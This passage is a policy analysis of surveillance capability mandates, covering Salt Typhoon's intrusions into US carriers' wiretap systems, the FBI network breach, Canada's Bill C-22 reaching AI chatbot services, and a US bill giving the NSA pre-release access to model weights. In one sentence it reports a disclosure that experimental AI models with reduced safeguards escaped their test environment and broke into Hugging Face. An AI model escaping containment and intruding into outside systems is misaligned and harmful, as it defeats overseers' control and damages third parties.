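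The hackers moved from one router to others by recording the traffic that carries network administrators' logins, some of it poorly encrypted or unencrypted, and using the passwords to take over more equipment. They also moved between companies over the private links that connect carriers with each other and with their customers. To keep their access, they opened extra entry points and built tunnels that blended in with normal traffic. Some of these techniques made their commands appear in the logs to come from inside the network, and at times they cleared the logs or turned off logging. Nextgov reports that many of the breached systems already had poor logging.

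The agencies still call the hackers' initial access "a critical information gap", so the advisory is good evidence of how these hackers usually operated but weaker evidence of how they entered any particular carrier.

The missing safeguards were mostly cheap and well known. Officials in the Biden administration said the campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier" for China if carriers had installed security updates, monitored their networks for unusual behavior and required more than a password from administrators, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. That claim stops short of saying these measures would have kept the hackers out. The advisory predicts that the hackers will adapt as their targets improve their defenses, and a state intelligence service could presumably have found or bought zero-days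 if carriers had fixed the known flaws.

### What the hackers took

In a joint statement on November 13, 2024, the FBI and CISA listed three kinds of compromised data: call records, the private communications of a limited number of people, and "certain information" that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated the list in almost the same words the following April. News reports often treat these losses as one, although they differ greatly in scale and in how they relate to wiretapping.

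The call records were by far the largest loss. An FBI official told reporters that most of them came from accounts in and around Washington. An intelligence service could use records like these to work out who meets whom in the US government without listening to any calls.

The hackers listened to or read the communications of far fewer people, most of them involved in government or politics. Officials confirmed that the hackers intercepted calls of at least one person affiliated with Donald Trump's campaign. Press reports put the number of high-profile targets at about 150, including Trump, JD Vance, members of Kamala Harris's staff and Senator Chuck Schumer. It is unclear how many of the 150 the hackers heard. Nextgov describes them as people whose communications the hackers accessed, while The Record describes them only as people the hackers wanted information about.

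The court-order material is the hardest to identify. Stars and Stripes, citing an official briefing in December 2024, reported that the hackers got into some of the portals agencies use to send carriers orders to monitor particular phone numbers. Agencies also use these portals for some foreign intelligence surveillance. The joint statement does not specify whether the copied information was the orders themselves, the numbers on them or the data the taps produced.

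| What the hackers took | Scale | Why it was in the carrier's network |
|---|---|---|
| Call records | A "large volume", mostly from the Washington area | Billing and running the network |
| Content of calls and messages | A "limited number" of people; press reports name about 150 targets | Calls and messages pass through it |
| Material under court orders | "Certain information"; no figure | Agencies send their orders to the carrier |

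### Whether the wiretap systems were the way in

At the December 2024 briefing, a senior FBI official told reporters anonymously that the hackers had accessed the systems built for CALEA, but had not necessarily entered through them "in all cases". In two victims' networks, investigators found that the hackers had explored other areas before moving to "the CALEA system and surrounding devices". The official's account is the best public evidence on whether the hackers entered through the CALEA systems, as some early commentary assumed.

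Taken literally, the official's wording does not rule out that the hackers entered some other carrier through its wiretap systems. A portal that accepts orders from outside agencies could in principle be an entrance. Two is also a small share of at least nine victims. The FBI relies on CALEA and has asked for more laws like it, so its officials have a reason to play down the law's part in the breach.

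Even so, the official's account fits the advisory, in which the hackers start with badly maintained routers and spread from there. At two carriers, the hackers reached the wiretap systems after they had got in. The public evidence doesn't show that they used those systems to get in anywhere.

This weakens the objection that CALEA made the carriers' whole networks easier to enter, but not the objection that it put something worth stealing inside a network the hackers could enter anyway. The official also told reporters that the hackers had "much broader" aims than the wiretap systems, so they would probably have attacked the carriers even without wiretaps to find.

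### The value of a target list

A foreign intelligence service can exploit knowing which of its agents are on a wiretap list. Suppose China has ten agents in the United States who all use the same carrier, and three of their numbers are on the carrier's list. China can withdraw those three, or leave them in place and have them say misleading things on the tapped phones. It can look for what the three have in common, such as a handler or a meeting place, to work out how the FBI found them. The dates on the orders show roughly when the FBI began to suspect each agent. China can also shift more work to the other seven.

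The officials at the briefing acknowledged that the portals would give the hackers some idea of which Chinese operatives and projects were under scrutiny. Chinese hackers who broke into Google in 2009–10 had reportedly looked for similar information.

CALEA systems also handle orders under Title I of FISA, which covers foreign powers and their agents, including Americans who work for them. A list that includes those orders might reveal whom the FBI suspects of working for Russia or Iran as well as China. The FBI official would not say which FISA systems the hackers had reached. Nextgov notes that the damage would be greater if they had seen anything from Section 702, a program that collects foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants.

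A target list is also short enough to read in full. One analyst could read through a list of every criminal wiretap that US judges authorize in a year, while someone with millions of call records has to know what to look for. The two are most useful together, because a spy can look up a number from the list in the call records to see whom its owner has been talking to.

A stolen list can also mislead the thief, because the FBI may be following some of the other seven agents in ways that one carrier's wiretap system would not show, such as with informants, hidden microphones or a tap on a second phone from another company. The list goes out of date as orders expire and judges approve new ones, so lasting access to the system is much more useful than a single copy. Officials have not disclosed how long the hackers could see the court-order material, which makes it hard to judge how much harm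 this part of the breach did.

### What the mandate added

Carriers would have had call records under any wiretap law, so CALEA contributed little or nothing to the theft of those records. Most of the damage from Salt Typhoon, measured by the number of people affected, was therefore unrelated to capability mandates.

It is less clear how far CALEA helped the hackers intercept calls. The joint statement does not explain how they did it. The advisory describes how the hackers copied traffic using features that routers already have, such as recording data or sending a duplicate to another connection. Engineers use these features to diagnose faults, and no wiretap law requires them. An intruder with that much control over the routers might not need a wiretap function. But picking one politician's calls out of the traffic on a large router is presumably much harder than entering a phone number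 into a system designed for wiretaps. If the hackers did use the CALEA systems to listen, the mandate saved them a lot of work, but officials have not confirmed that they did.

The mandate's role is clearest in the theft of the court-order material, but even there it was only part of the cause. Any carrier that helps the police with wiretaps must know which numbers to tap, as phone companies did before CALEA. A carrier that only hands over stored records under court orders also learns whom the police are interested in. Some of what the hackers copied may have come from such requests, which would exist without a capability mandate. CALEA required every carrier to keep working wiretap equipment, which carriers then connected to networks that outsiders could reach. Landau and other critics had warned about this for years.

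The breach of the wiretap systems is still the clearest case of foreign capture in the United States. The hackers got into systems that the law requires carriers to run, and took material meant for American investigators. They seem to have needed much less ingenuity than the intruders in Athens, since they relied largely on old flaws and poor passwords. The case is therefore good evidence that carriers neglect security, but weaker evidence that no carrier could protect a wiretap system.

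The officials at the December briefing advised worried customers to use encrypted messages and calls, although the FBI usually criticizes encryption. Encryption would protect conversations but not the list of targets.

### Whether the hackers are gone

As of December 2026, no US agency appears to have confirmed that the hackers are out of all the carriers' networks. At the briefing two years earlier, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, said it was impossible to predict when that would happen. Officials suggested that they had cleared some networks but not others.

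The August 2025 advisory explains why the hackers are so difficult to remove. They keep several ways into each network and sometimes break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to check whether anyone has noticed them. If a carrier closes one entrance, the hackers learn of the investigation and can hide better elsewhere, including at other companies. The agencies therefore recommend finding all of the hackers' access before removing it all at once. In 2005, by contrast, Vodafone Greece removed the rogue software within days of learning about it.

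In November 2025 the FCC wrote that attackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities used in the Salt Typhoon attacks. This suggests that carriers had not finished their repairs, though it doesn't prove that the original intruders were still inside the networks.

Cutting off the hackers' outside connections may be difficult too. A bipartisan congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States after regulators tried to push them out (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). One carrier's network appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This is fairly weak evidence that the carrier helped the hackers, because internet traffic routinely passes through networks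 whose owners know nothing about it.

### The breach at the FBI

On February 17, 2026, the FBI noticed unusual activity on one of its networks. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* identifies the network as the Digital Collection System Network and quotes the FBI's notice to Congress, which the Associated Press had obtained. The unclassified system held personal information about people under investigation, as well as "returns from legal process", including the results of pen-register and trap-and-trace surveillance.

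A pen register records the numbers that a phone calls, and a trap-and-trace device records the numbers that call it. Neither records what anyone says. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) accurately describes the networks as the ones the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, but the passages quoted from the notice do not mention recorded conversations, so they are not evidence that the hackers got any.

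The hackers came in through a company that supplies a commercial internet provider, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The FBI's security therefore depended partly on a supplier to its internet provider, which the FBI may have had little power to check. Fox News reported that the breach affected FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, not at headquarters.

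On March 23, senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" under a 2014 law on federal information security, which requires the government to report it to Congress. The department also set up a working group to improve its defenses and its response to attacks. Politico's sources linked the hackers to China. The FBI's notice in early March did not name a suspect, and the press accounts do not establish that Salt Typhoon was responsible.

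Damon Small, a director of the security company Xcape, blamed the loss of experienced staff. Days before February 28, Kash Patel, the FBI's director, had fired almost two dozen employees, many of whom worked on cyber and counterintelligence cases. The FBI had probably already noticed the hackers, so those dismissals are unlikely to explain the breach. Earlier cuts at CISA and the NSA might have contributed, though Small offered no evidence that they did.

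The hackers stole data that surveillance had already produced and, as far as anyone has reported, did not use an access point in a carrier's network. Pen registers are much older than CALEA, and police would store their results somewhere even if carriers had no duty to make their networks ready for taps. The FBI breach is therefore poor evidence about capability mandates themselves. It does expose a gap in their safeguards, because CALEA's rule that a carrier employee must activate each tap does not protect data once it has reached the agency.

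The breach is also a reason to doubt that direct access would better protect target lists from foreign spies. Under a system like SORM, hackers cannot steal a list from a carrier, because only the agency knows whom it is tapping. But hackers reached information about the FBI's suspects even though the FBI is a major counterintelligence agency with a strong interest in hiding their names. An agency that held every carrier's list would be a more attractive target than any single carrier.

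### Section 105 as a security duty

Section 105 of CALEA allows taps only with legal authority and a carrier employee's help. On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that the section also obliges carriers to secure their networks. The privacy group EPIC's announcement, *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), describes the ruling as an explicit response to Salt Typhoon.

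The FCC reasoned from the words "shall ensure" and "only" that if a carrier must ensure that only lawful interceptions take place, it must prevent all others, whoever carries them out. It said a carrier was unlikely to do this without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting what each employee can access and requiring more than a password to log in. It also said that failing to fix known flaws would appear to break the law. The measures had to cover the whole company, because attackers can enter through an ordinary office system and then reach the surveillance equipment. The FBI official had described much the same sequence at two carriers a month earlier.

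The ruling took effect at once. The FCC also proposed detailed rules that would have required a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, to draw up plans for managing cybersecurity risks.

Three trade associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC in February 2025 to withdraw the ruling. EPIC opposed the request, and in July it joined staff from two other policy groups, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute, in meeting with the FCC to defend the ruling (EPIC, 2025). On November 20 the FCC, by then under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, voted two to one to rescind the ruling and the proposed rules.

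The FCC (2025) gave several legal reasons. Section 105 applies to interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", but the January ruling had extended it to the carrier's entire business. Most courts take "interception" to mean acquiring a communication while it is being transmitted, so the section does not cover stored data. The FCC also concluded that it can enforce CALEA only by adopting formal rules after inviting public comment, which it had not done in January.

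The FCC also thought the ruling was bad policy because the duty was too vague to tell carriers which weaknesses to repair first and took no account of a carrier's size or risks. It preferred voluntary cooperation, noting that carriers had sped up their security updates and begun sharing more information about threats. Carr said that no intelligence official had encouraged him to support the January ruling, and that he had been told it would discourage cooperation. The industry welcomed the reversal, but for a somewhat different reason. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) calls the old ruling "prescriptive", which is hard to reconcile with the FCC's complaint that it was vague.

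In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez argued that section 105 plainly does impose a security duty and that voluntary promises would not stop state hackers. If the problem was a lack of clarity or public comment, she wrote, the FCC should have improved the ruling instead of discarding it. The majority declined her proposal for a bipartisan rulemaking to do this. She also pointed out that the other security requirements the majority listed had not dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited.

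The majority has the better argument about the text. The words "within its switching premises" limit what section 105 covers, and the January ruling gave them little effect. The point about stored data also matters, since most of what Salt Typhoon took was stored call records, which section 105 may never have protected. But neither argument rules out a narrower duty to stop intruders from activating taps inside the switch, and the FCC could have written rules for that.

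The majority's policy argument is weaker. Its evidence that voluntary cooperation was working came largely from a letter by the same trade associations, whose industry had failed to keep the hackers out. Carriers must still follow security rules that the FCC adopted in 1999 under section 105, and the FCC reviews their policies for doing so. But these rules were in force throughout the Salt Typhoon campaign and did not prevent it.

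### The withheld report and the voluntary bill

In June 2022, before the hacks became public, a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications networks and called the situation "perilous". CISA withheld the report for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to publish it. It came out through a lawsuit, and *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) described its findings in November 2026.

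Senator Ron Wyden, whose office was briefed on the report in 2023, said that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks. That is probably too strong. One weakness the report identified was in SS7, an old set of rules phone networks use to exchange information about calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, and one said they had used it only for early reconnaissance. The advisory dates the wider activity to at least 2021, so some of the intrusions may have begun before CISA had the report. Congress also might not have acted quickly. Wyden's objection to the secrecy is stronger, because the secrecy kept the report's findings from people who could have pressed carriers to improve their security.

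On September 24, 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. It would set up a working group of carriers, suppliers, security experts and federal officials to write a list of good security practices. The group would review the list every two years and update it after any major incident. Carriers could choose whether to follow the practices and ask an independent assessor to certify that they did.

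Cruz argues that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated. Warner had criticized the FCC's reversal, and he and other Democrats had warned that voluntary codes without penalties would let China continue hacking. Warner may have decided that a voluntary bill was the most he could get through Congress. Certification could still have some effect if large customers, such as government departments, refused to buy from carriers that lacked it. But the bill would not penalize a carrier for ignoring the list, and CALEA would still require that carrier to keep its network ready for wiretaps.

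## Canada's Bill C-22 and access to online and AI services

CALEA exempts information services, so it probably doesn't require chatbot companies to enable wiretaps. Canada is close to passing a law without that exemption. Bill C-22, introduced by the government in March 2026, would let the government require almost any online service to build and maintain ways to give police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) the user data they have legal authority to obtain.

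The Senate passed the bill on December 3, 2026, by 58 votes to 6 with three abstentions, according to law professor Michael Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026). The bill is not yet law because senators amended it, and the House of Commons must now decide whether to accept their changes.

Part 1 of the bill changes investigators' legal powers. The capability mandate is in Part 2, which would create a separate statute, the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act. The House passed its version in June after restricting debate, according to Canada Regulatory Review's *Bill C-22*.

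### Whether the bill covers a chatbot

The text that the House passed, published by the Parliament of Canada, defines an "electronic service" as any service, or feature of a service, that involves creating, recording, storing, processing, transmitting, receiving or making available information in digital form. Anyone who provides such a service is an "electronic service provider" if they provide it to people in Canada or do business there. The definition mentions enabling communications only as one possible purpose.

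A chatbot does nearly everything on that list. It receives a prompt, processes it and creates an answer, and the company usually stores both. The definition would cover a company with no office in Canada as long as it served people there. It is hard to see how a court could read it to exclude ChatGPT.

Officials have confirmed this in general terms. At the Senate's first hearing, in early November, the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, called the term "deliberately broad" and described the core of the group as telephone, satellite and social media companies. When a senator asked about VPN services, which hide a user's location and traffic, he replied that expansion to other platforms "is not what is immediately envisioned", but that the government wanted to be able to expand as technology develops. He mentioned AI in the same exchange, and *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026)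 reports that officials said the law could reach AI services. Officials also acknowledged that the law's language is broader than that of any comparable country they had examined.

### What a provider could have to build

The bill would impose few duties on a company just for being an electronic service provider. One is to help officials test access equipment if the minister asks. Heavier obligations would come from either regulations for "core providers" or an order to one company.

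| | Regulation | Ministerial order |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it can bind | Classes of core provider listed in a schedule, which cabinet can change | Any electronic service provider |
| Who decides | Cabinet | The minister, with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval |
| How long it lasts | Until cabinet changes it | Up to two years |

Regulations could require core providers to develop, test and maintain the technical means to extract information, organize it and give it to investigators. They could also require particular equipment. An order could impose any of the same duties on a company not covered by the schedule, and would override the regulations if they conflicted. The minister did not include AI companies when describing core providers, so a chatbot company would more likely face these duties through an order.

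If the minister ordered a chatbot company to be able to send a user's conversations to the police within an hour of receiving a warrant, the company would need software that finds the account, copies the conversations, formats them as required and sends them. Each warrant would name one person, but the software would have to work for every user because the company could not know in advance whom a warrant would name. The software would be an access point in the same sense as the interception function in a telephone switch.

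The bill defines access to include interception as well as obtaining stored documents, so an order might also require live copying. It is less clear that investigators could get legal authority for that, because Canada's interception law deals with communications between people, and a court might have to decide whether typing to a machine counts. In a separate debate about online harms, Geist (2026) pointed out that a prompt is typically visible only to the user and the provider. If investigators cannot get it from the user's device, they would have to get it from the provider.

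The bill would also let the government require companies to keep metadata, which for a telephone company means mainly call records and location data. The House of Commons public safety committee's *SECU Committee Report* (2026) cut the retention limit from one year to six months and allowed retention only of categories essential to investigations. The rules may not require a company to keep the content of messages, web browsing history or social media activity. For a chatbot, prompts and answers would be content, so a retention rule could cover when a user logged in and from what address, but not what they asked.

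Bill C-22 might require companies to collect new data. The Government of Canada's *Lawful access* says companies generally already collect the metadata. However, public safety officials told senators that limiting the duty to such data would undermine one of the bill's key goals. As an example of what they wanted companies to keep, they cited signals between phones and cell towers. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) also quotes a senior police officer as saying that it "becomes problematic" when a provider objects that collection doesn't fit its business model. An AI company that advertises keeping no logs would face this conflict with its business model if it received an order.

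### Secrecy and supervision

The bill would bar a company from revealing the contents of a ministerial order, or that it had received one, without permission. In June the House committee softened this rule slightly. An order can now allow some disclosure, the minister can authorize more, and the minister must let a company inform a regulator if the information is relevant to the regulator's work.

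Officials inside the security system would mainly supervise the orders. The Intelligence Commissioner would assess whether the minister's decision was reasonable, and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency would receive a copy of each order. The company could comment before the minister made the order and could challenge it afterwards in the Federal Court if it first gave the minister 15 days' notice. The public would get a redacted annual report.

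Keeping a suspect's name secret protects an investigation. Hiding the existence of a capability for two years at a time is harder to justify, because outside researchers cannot test equipment they don't know about. A researcher found the flaws in Cisco's wiretap design because the design was public. The government would presumably answer that criminals would avoid any service they knew had an access point. That is probably true of some criminals, but it also gives everyone else a reason to want to know which services have one.

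The bill does more about security than CALEA's one-sentence rule. Cabinet could set security requirements for the premises where companies handle access requests, and rules on the clearance and location of the staff who handle them. But Cabinet would not have to do so, and a company could receive an order to build an access point before any such rules existed.

### The exception for systemic vulnerabilities

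A provider does not have to comply with a regulation or order if doing so would introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its service or prevent it from fixing one. The House's text defines the term as a weakness in protections such as encryption or authentication that creates a credible risk that an unauthorized person could access secure information. The original bill required a "substantial" risk. The House version also tied the risk to recognized international technical standards, but the Senate removed that condition and added the risk that someone could alter data.

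Both chambers' versions exclude a risk that relates only to people under a warrant or similar authority. Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, told senators that this leaves room to order companies to build access into their systems. Suppose a messaging company had to add a feature that silently copies an investigator into an encrypted conversation. The government could argue that the risk affects only suspects, since the company would switch on the feature only for them. The company could reply that the feature is in everyone's app and whoever hijacked it could switch it on for any user.

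The company would have the better technical argument. In Athens, the intruders used a wiretap function that the carrier had never switched on. But the company would rely on a legal interpretation that no court has tested, and it would risk a financial penalty if it lost.

The exception also has a gap that matters more for chatbots. It covers weaknesses in a service's protections but not the creation of new things worth stealing. An access point with strong passwords and good encryption might well not count as a vulnerability, but it would still give intruders who entered another way something valuable to find, as Salt Typhoon found at two American carriers.

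A separate clause copies CALEA's limit on decryption, so a provider would not have to unlock messages for which it holds no key. This should help Signal, an encrypted messaging service that does not hold its users' keys. It gives chatbot users almost no protection, because a model on the company's servers has to process the prompt unencrypted to answer it. Only people who run a model on their own equipment would avoid sending a company readable prompts.

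Senator Yuen Pau Woo tried to strengthen the clause on the last day of debate. His amendment would have stopped the government from using Part 2 to make providers decrypt information or bypass or weaken any electronic protection. Senators rejected it by 49 votes to 13. Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode police powers, and also that it was unnecessary because the bill doesn't touch end-to-end encryption. A colleague asked how both could be true, and Dean answered, "I obviously believe it can." If the government has no plan to weaken encryption, the amendment would have restricted it little, so its rejection is some evidence that the government wants to keep that option.

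Senator Pierre Dalphond defended the existing clause by pointing to CALEA and asked why Canada should demand less of Signal and the large technology companies than the United States does. Geist correctly replies that CALEA does not apply to messaging services. Canada would be copying an American limit into a law that applies much more broadly.

### The government's case

The government first argues that the bill gives investigators no new right to anyone's data. In notes for a speech in May, the Government of Canada (2026) stated that Part 2 "does not create new authorities" to intercept communications or obtain information. Police would still need a warrant or another legal order. This description of Part 2 is accurate, but it would also fit almost any capability mandate. Such laws are meant to make existing powers work where they now fail, which increases the amount of surveillance that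 can take place.

The government's examples of failure are fairly persuasive. In Saskatchewan, investigators of drug and human trafficking got a warrant to intercept data from a suspect's iPhone, but the phone company could not do it, and the investigators abandoned the case. In another, a 16-year-old girl had been missing for ten days when she made an emergency call. Her carrier could identify the nearest cell tower but not the phone's last location, which delayed the search. The government presents these as scenarios, without names or dates that would let anyone check them.

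All of the government's examples involve telephones. They support the kind of mandate for phone companies that most rich countries already have, but give no reason to extend it to AI services. A chatbot company that stores conversations can already produce them when a court orders it to.

The government also denies that the bill creates "backdoors", which it defines as hidden mechanisms that bypass security controls. The wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon reached were not backdoors by that definition either, because carriers knew about them and investigators had to go through the carrier. So the denial may be true even if the bill creates access that intruders could capture.

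The promise of no direct access is more substantial. The company would stay in control of its systems and hand over data only after receiving legal authorization. The House added a clause that regulations cannot confer authority to access personal information. That clause limits agencies' authority without limiting what the equipment could do, so the safeguard would depend partly on the details of each regulation or order.

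The bill also would not affect existing private agreements between companies and agencies on assistance, or prevent new ones. The FBI's exigent letters grew out of agreements like these, though nothing in Bill C-22 makes a similar practice likely in Canada.

### Salt Typhoon in the Canadian debate

The most detailed objections come from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. *(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Robertson and Israel, 2026) asks Parliament to withdraw Part 2, and argues that it applies to an almost unlimited range of companies, with flexible safeguards and little scrutiny by judges. The paper was written before the June amendments, which addressed some of its complaints but did not narrow the definition of a provider.

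The Canadian government says Canada is the only member of the G7, the European Union or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance without a law of this kind. Khoo and colleagues answer that the Five Eyes members' laws differ widely. New Zealand and the United States have no general duty to retain data, and their capability mandates cover only telephone and internet access companies. Only Australia and Britain have laws close to the Canadian bill. Both sides can be right, because Canada lacks a law that its allies have, and its bill goes beyond what half of its Five Eyes allies require.

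On security, critics cite Salt Typhoon, the NSA's interest in foreign wiretap systems and the flaws it reportedly found in CALEA switches. Salt Typhoon is the best of this evidence, but it supports the case against the retention rules more than the case against access points, because most of what the hackers took was call records that carriers already kept. If Canada makes its carriers keep location signals that they now discard, a hacker who copied them could trace months of people's movements. The mandate would clearly be to blame for that part of any future breach. Geist asked senators to remove retention from the bill or limit it to 30 days, which would considerably reduce the amount of data stored.

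In an October speech to the Senate (*Bill C-22*), Woo also argued that new evidence of AI's usefulness to attackers had appeared since the House vote. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that experimental models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If capable AI attackers become cheap to run, more people will be able to try what only a few intelligence services could do in 2004. This risk applies to every computer system, but a company can shut down an ordinary system it cannot defend, whereas it would need the government's permission to remove a mandated one.

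Companies object too. *No Compromise* (Geist, 2026) reports that Apple and Google were among the last witnesses to raise concerns. Signal told committees in both chambers that it would leave Canada before it compromised its service. A threat to leave is partly a bargaining tactic, but Signal's is fairly believable because privacy is the main thing it offers. A large AI company with many Canadian customers would have more to lose by leaving.

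Police groups opposed further changes, including a requirement that every obligation be necessary and proportionate, but the Senate committee added that requirement by 10 votes to 2. The House text already required the minister to consider privacy, cost and cybersecurity, but the minister could consider them and then disregard them. Under the Senate's version, cabinet or the minister must be satisfied that the obligation is necessary and proportionate. The government opposed this amendment, so the House may reject it.

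Another objection concerns foreign police. Canada has been negotiating an agreement with the United States that would help each country's investigators get data from the other's companies. Khoo and colleagues fear that people in Canada would lose some of their protection under Canadian constitutional law. Foreign use of an access point built for Canadian agencies would not be capture if Parliament approved it openly, but it would still be a use that the public did not have in mind when the bill passed.

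### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain has already tried a broad mandate on a company that could not read its users' data. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to iCloud backups under Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys with the user. The Washington Post revealed the order that February. Apple withdrew the setting from British users instead of building the access. That left their backups under ordinary encryption, which Apple can undo.

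The order caused a dispute with the United States because it reportedly covered Apple's customers worldwide. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs urged Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, to press Britain to withdraw it. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand where it affected Americans. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. As of June 2026, according to Khoo and colleagues, a legal challenge to the British powers was still under way and the setting was still unavailable in Britain.

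British users became less secure in this case even though nobody captured anything. Their backups are now open to police with a warrant and to anyone who breaks deeply enough into Apple's systems. Bill C-22's decryption clause would probably rule out an order to unlock backups for which Apple has no key. It would less clearly rule out pressure on Apple to stop offering the setting. Woo's amendment might have covered such pressure.

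The British orders became known only because someone leaked them. Canada's secrecy rule would similarly make it an offence for a company to explain why it had withdrawn a feature, unless the minister allowed it to.

### How American police get chatbot conversations

American investigators can already obtain chatbot conversations without a capability mandate. They generally rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires a warrant for the content of stored messages but only a subpoena for basic account details. Congress wrote the act for email and remote data storage, and courts have not fully settled how it applies to chatbots. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing what users have written.

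In October 2025, Forbes reported what seems to have been the first known warrant of this kind. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts. The agents asked OpenAI for information on whoever had written them. They were trying to identify a person from text, which an ordinary wiretap cannot do. OpenAI could help only because it had stored the conversations.

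A mandate like Canada's would let investigators get data faster, in a standard format and possibly live. It could also cover companies that designed their services to have little to hand over. The gain to investigators looks small when a company already stores its users' conversations for months.

### The surveillance database at Google

A company can become a target for spies simply by answering warrants. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network, stolen intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. More than three years later, current and former US officials told the Washington Post that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about American surveillance orders. The officials believed China wanted to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

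CALEA did not cover Gmail, but Google would still have needed a record of surveillance orders to track which accounts they covered and what it had sent. If the officials were right, Chinese hackers went after a list of surveillance targets at a company that was not required to build in intercept capability, more than a decade before Salt Typhoon reached similar material at the carriers.

The evidence is weaker than it is for Salt Typhoon. The officials were anonymous, Google had not mentioned the database in its announcement, and it is unclear how much the hackers learned. Even so, the account is plausible, because a foreign service would find the list just as useful whether or not a law had required the equipment behind it.

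AI companies that receive many warrants will have lists like Google's whether or not Bill C-22 passes, so critics cannot attribute all of the danger of a stolen list to the mandate. But a company without a mandate has more freedom to reduce that danger. It can process requests by hand, keep the records on a computer with no network connection, and delete them when a case ends. A regulation that required fast electronic delivery would make the first two difficult.

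The mandate would make the most difference at companies that delete conversations quickly or cannot read them. An order under Part 2 could create a way for both police and hackers to copy conversations at these companies, which neither can do now.

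## Proposals to give the state access to AI models

Canada's Bill C-22 concerns what people type into AI services. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to an advanced model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, at least 21 days before releasing it.

Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on July 21, 2026. AIP's science-policy news page *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends and notes that it would create the first federal mandate for access to such models before release.

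### What the company would hand over

The U.S. Senate bill *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests for deciding which models qualify.

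The company would have to "make available" to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including the weights and the files and software needed to run them. Warner probably intends the company to deliver a copy, since the requirement to include files and software makes most sense if the NSA means to run the model on its own machines. King & Spalding's lawyers advise companies to prepare for a "secure transfer of sensitive model assets". But the wording does not clearly require delivery, and a company might argue that it had complied if NSA staff could work with the weights in the company's own data center.

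The NSA would test the model and send the company guidance, but the company could ignore it and the NSA could not block the release. King & Spalding's lawyers point out that the bill has no rule for tests still unfinished after 21 days and no procedure for settling disputes over the results. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have since drafted a tougher bill that would let the government keep unsafe models off the market.

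If a company released a covered model without giving the NSA access, the Attorney General would give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. After that, the company would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. Only the NSA could issue that guidance, so the agency would partly control the size of the fine. The minimum would be $36.5 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

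The duty begins only when a company plans to release a model. A company could use a more capable model internally for as long as it liked without telling the NSA.

### Storage, use and deletion

The bill sets almost no rules for how the NSA must handle the weights. It requires a "secure environment" for testing but does not specify who may copy the weights, what the agency may use them for, or when it must delete them. Without a deletion rule, the NSA could end up with a copy of nearly every advanced model that American companies have released.

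Warner's bill has much stronger safeguards for intelligence the NSA shares with AI companies than for company secrets the NSA holds. The bill would set up a program for sharing this intelligence and require the NSA to write policies on how companies handle, store and pass it on, with audits to check compliance. Companies could use the intelligence "solely" against malicious foreign activity aimed at the supply chains of models the government buys.

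The NSA would also have to open its test system to operators of critical infrastructure, their software suppliers, outside researchers and other federal agencies. Most users would presumably question the model without seeing its weights, but they would have accounts on a system connected to the weights, and an intruder could steal their passwords. The bill directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, so it is unclear where the tests would run.

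A later draft could fix most of the gaps in Warner's bill. The voluntary testing program that Trump ordered in June 2026, set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, use and nondisclosure. The gaps are therefore better evidence of incomplete drafting than of a weakness in all such mandates.

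### Why the NSA

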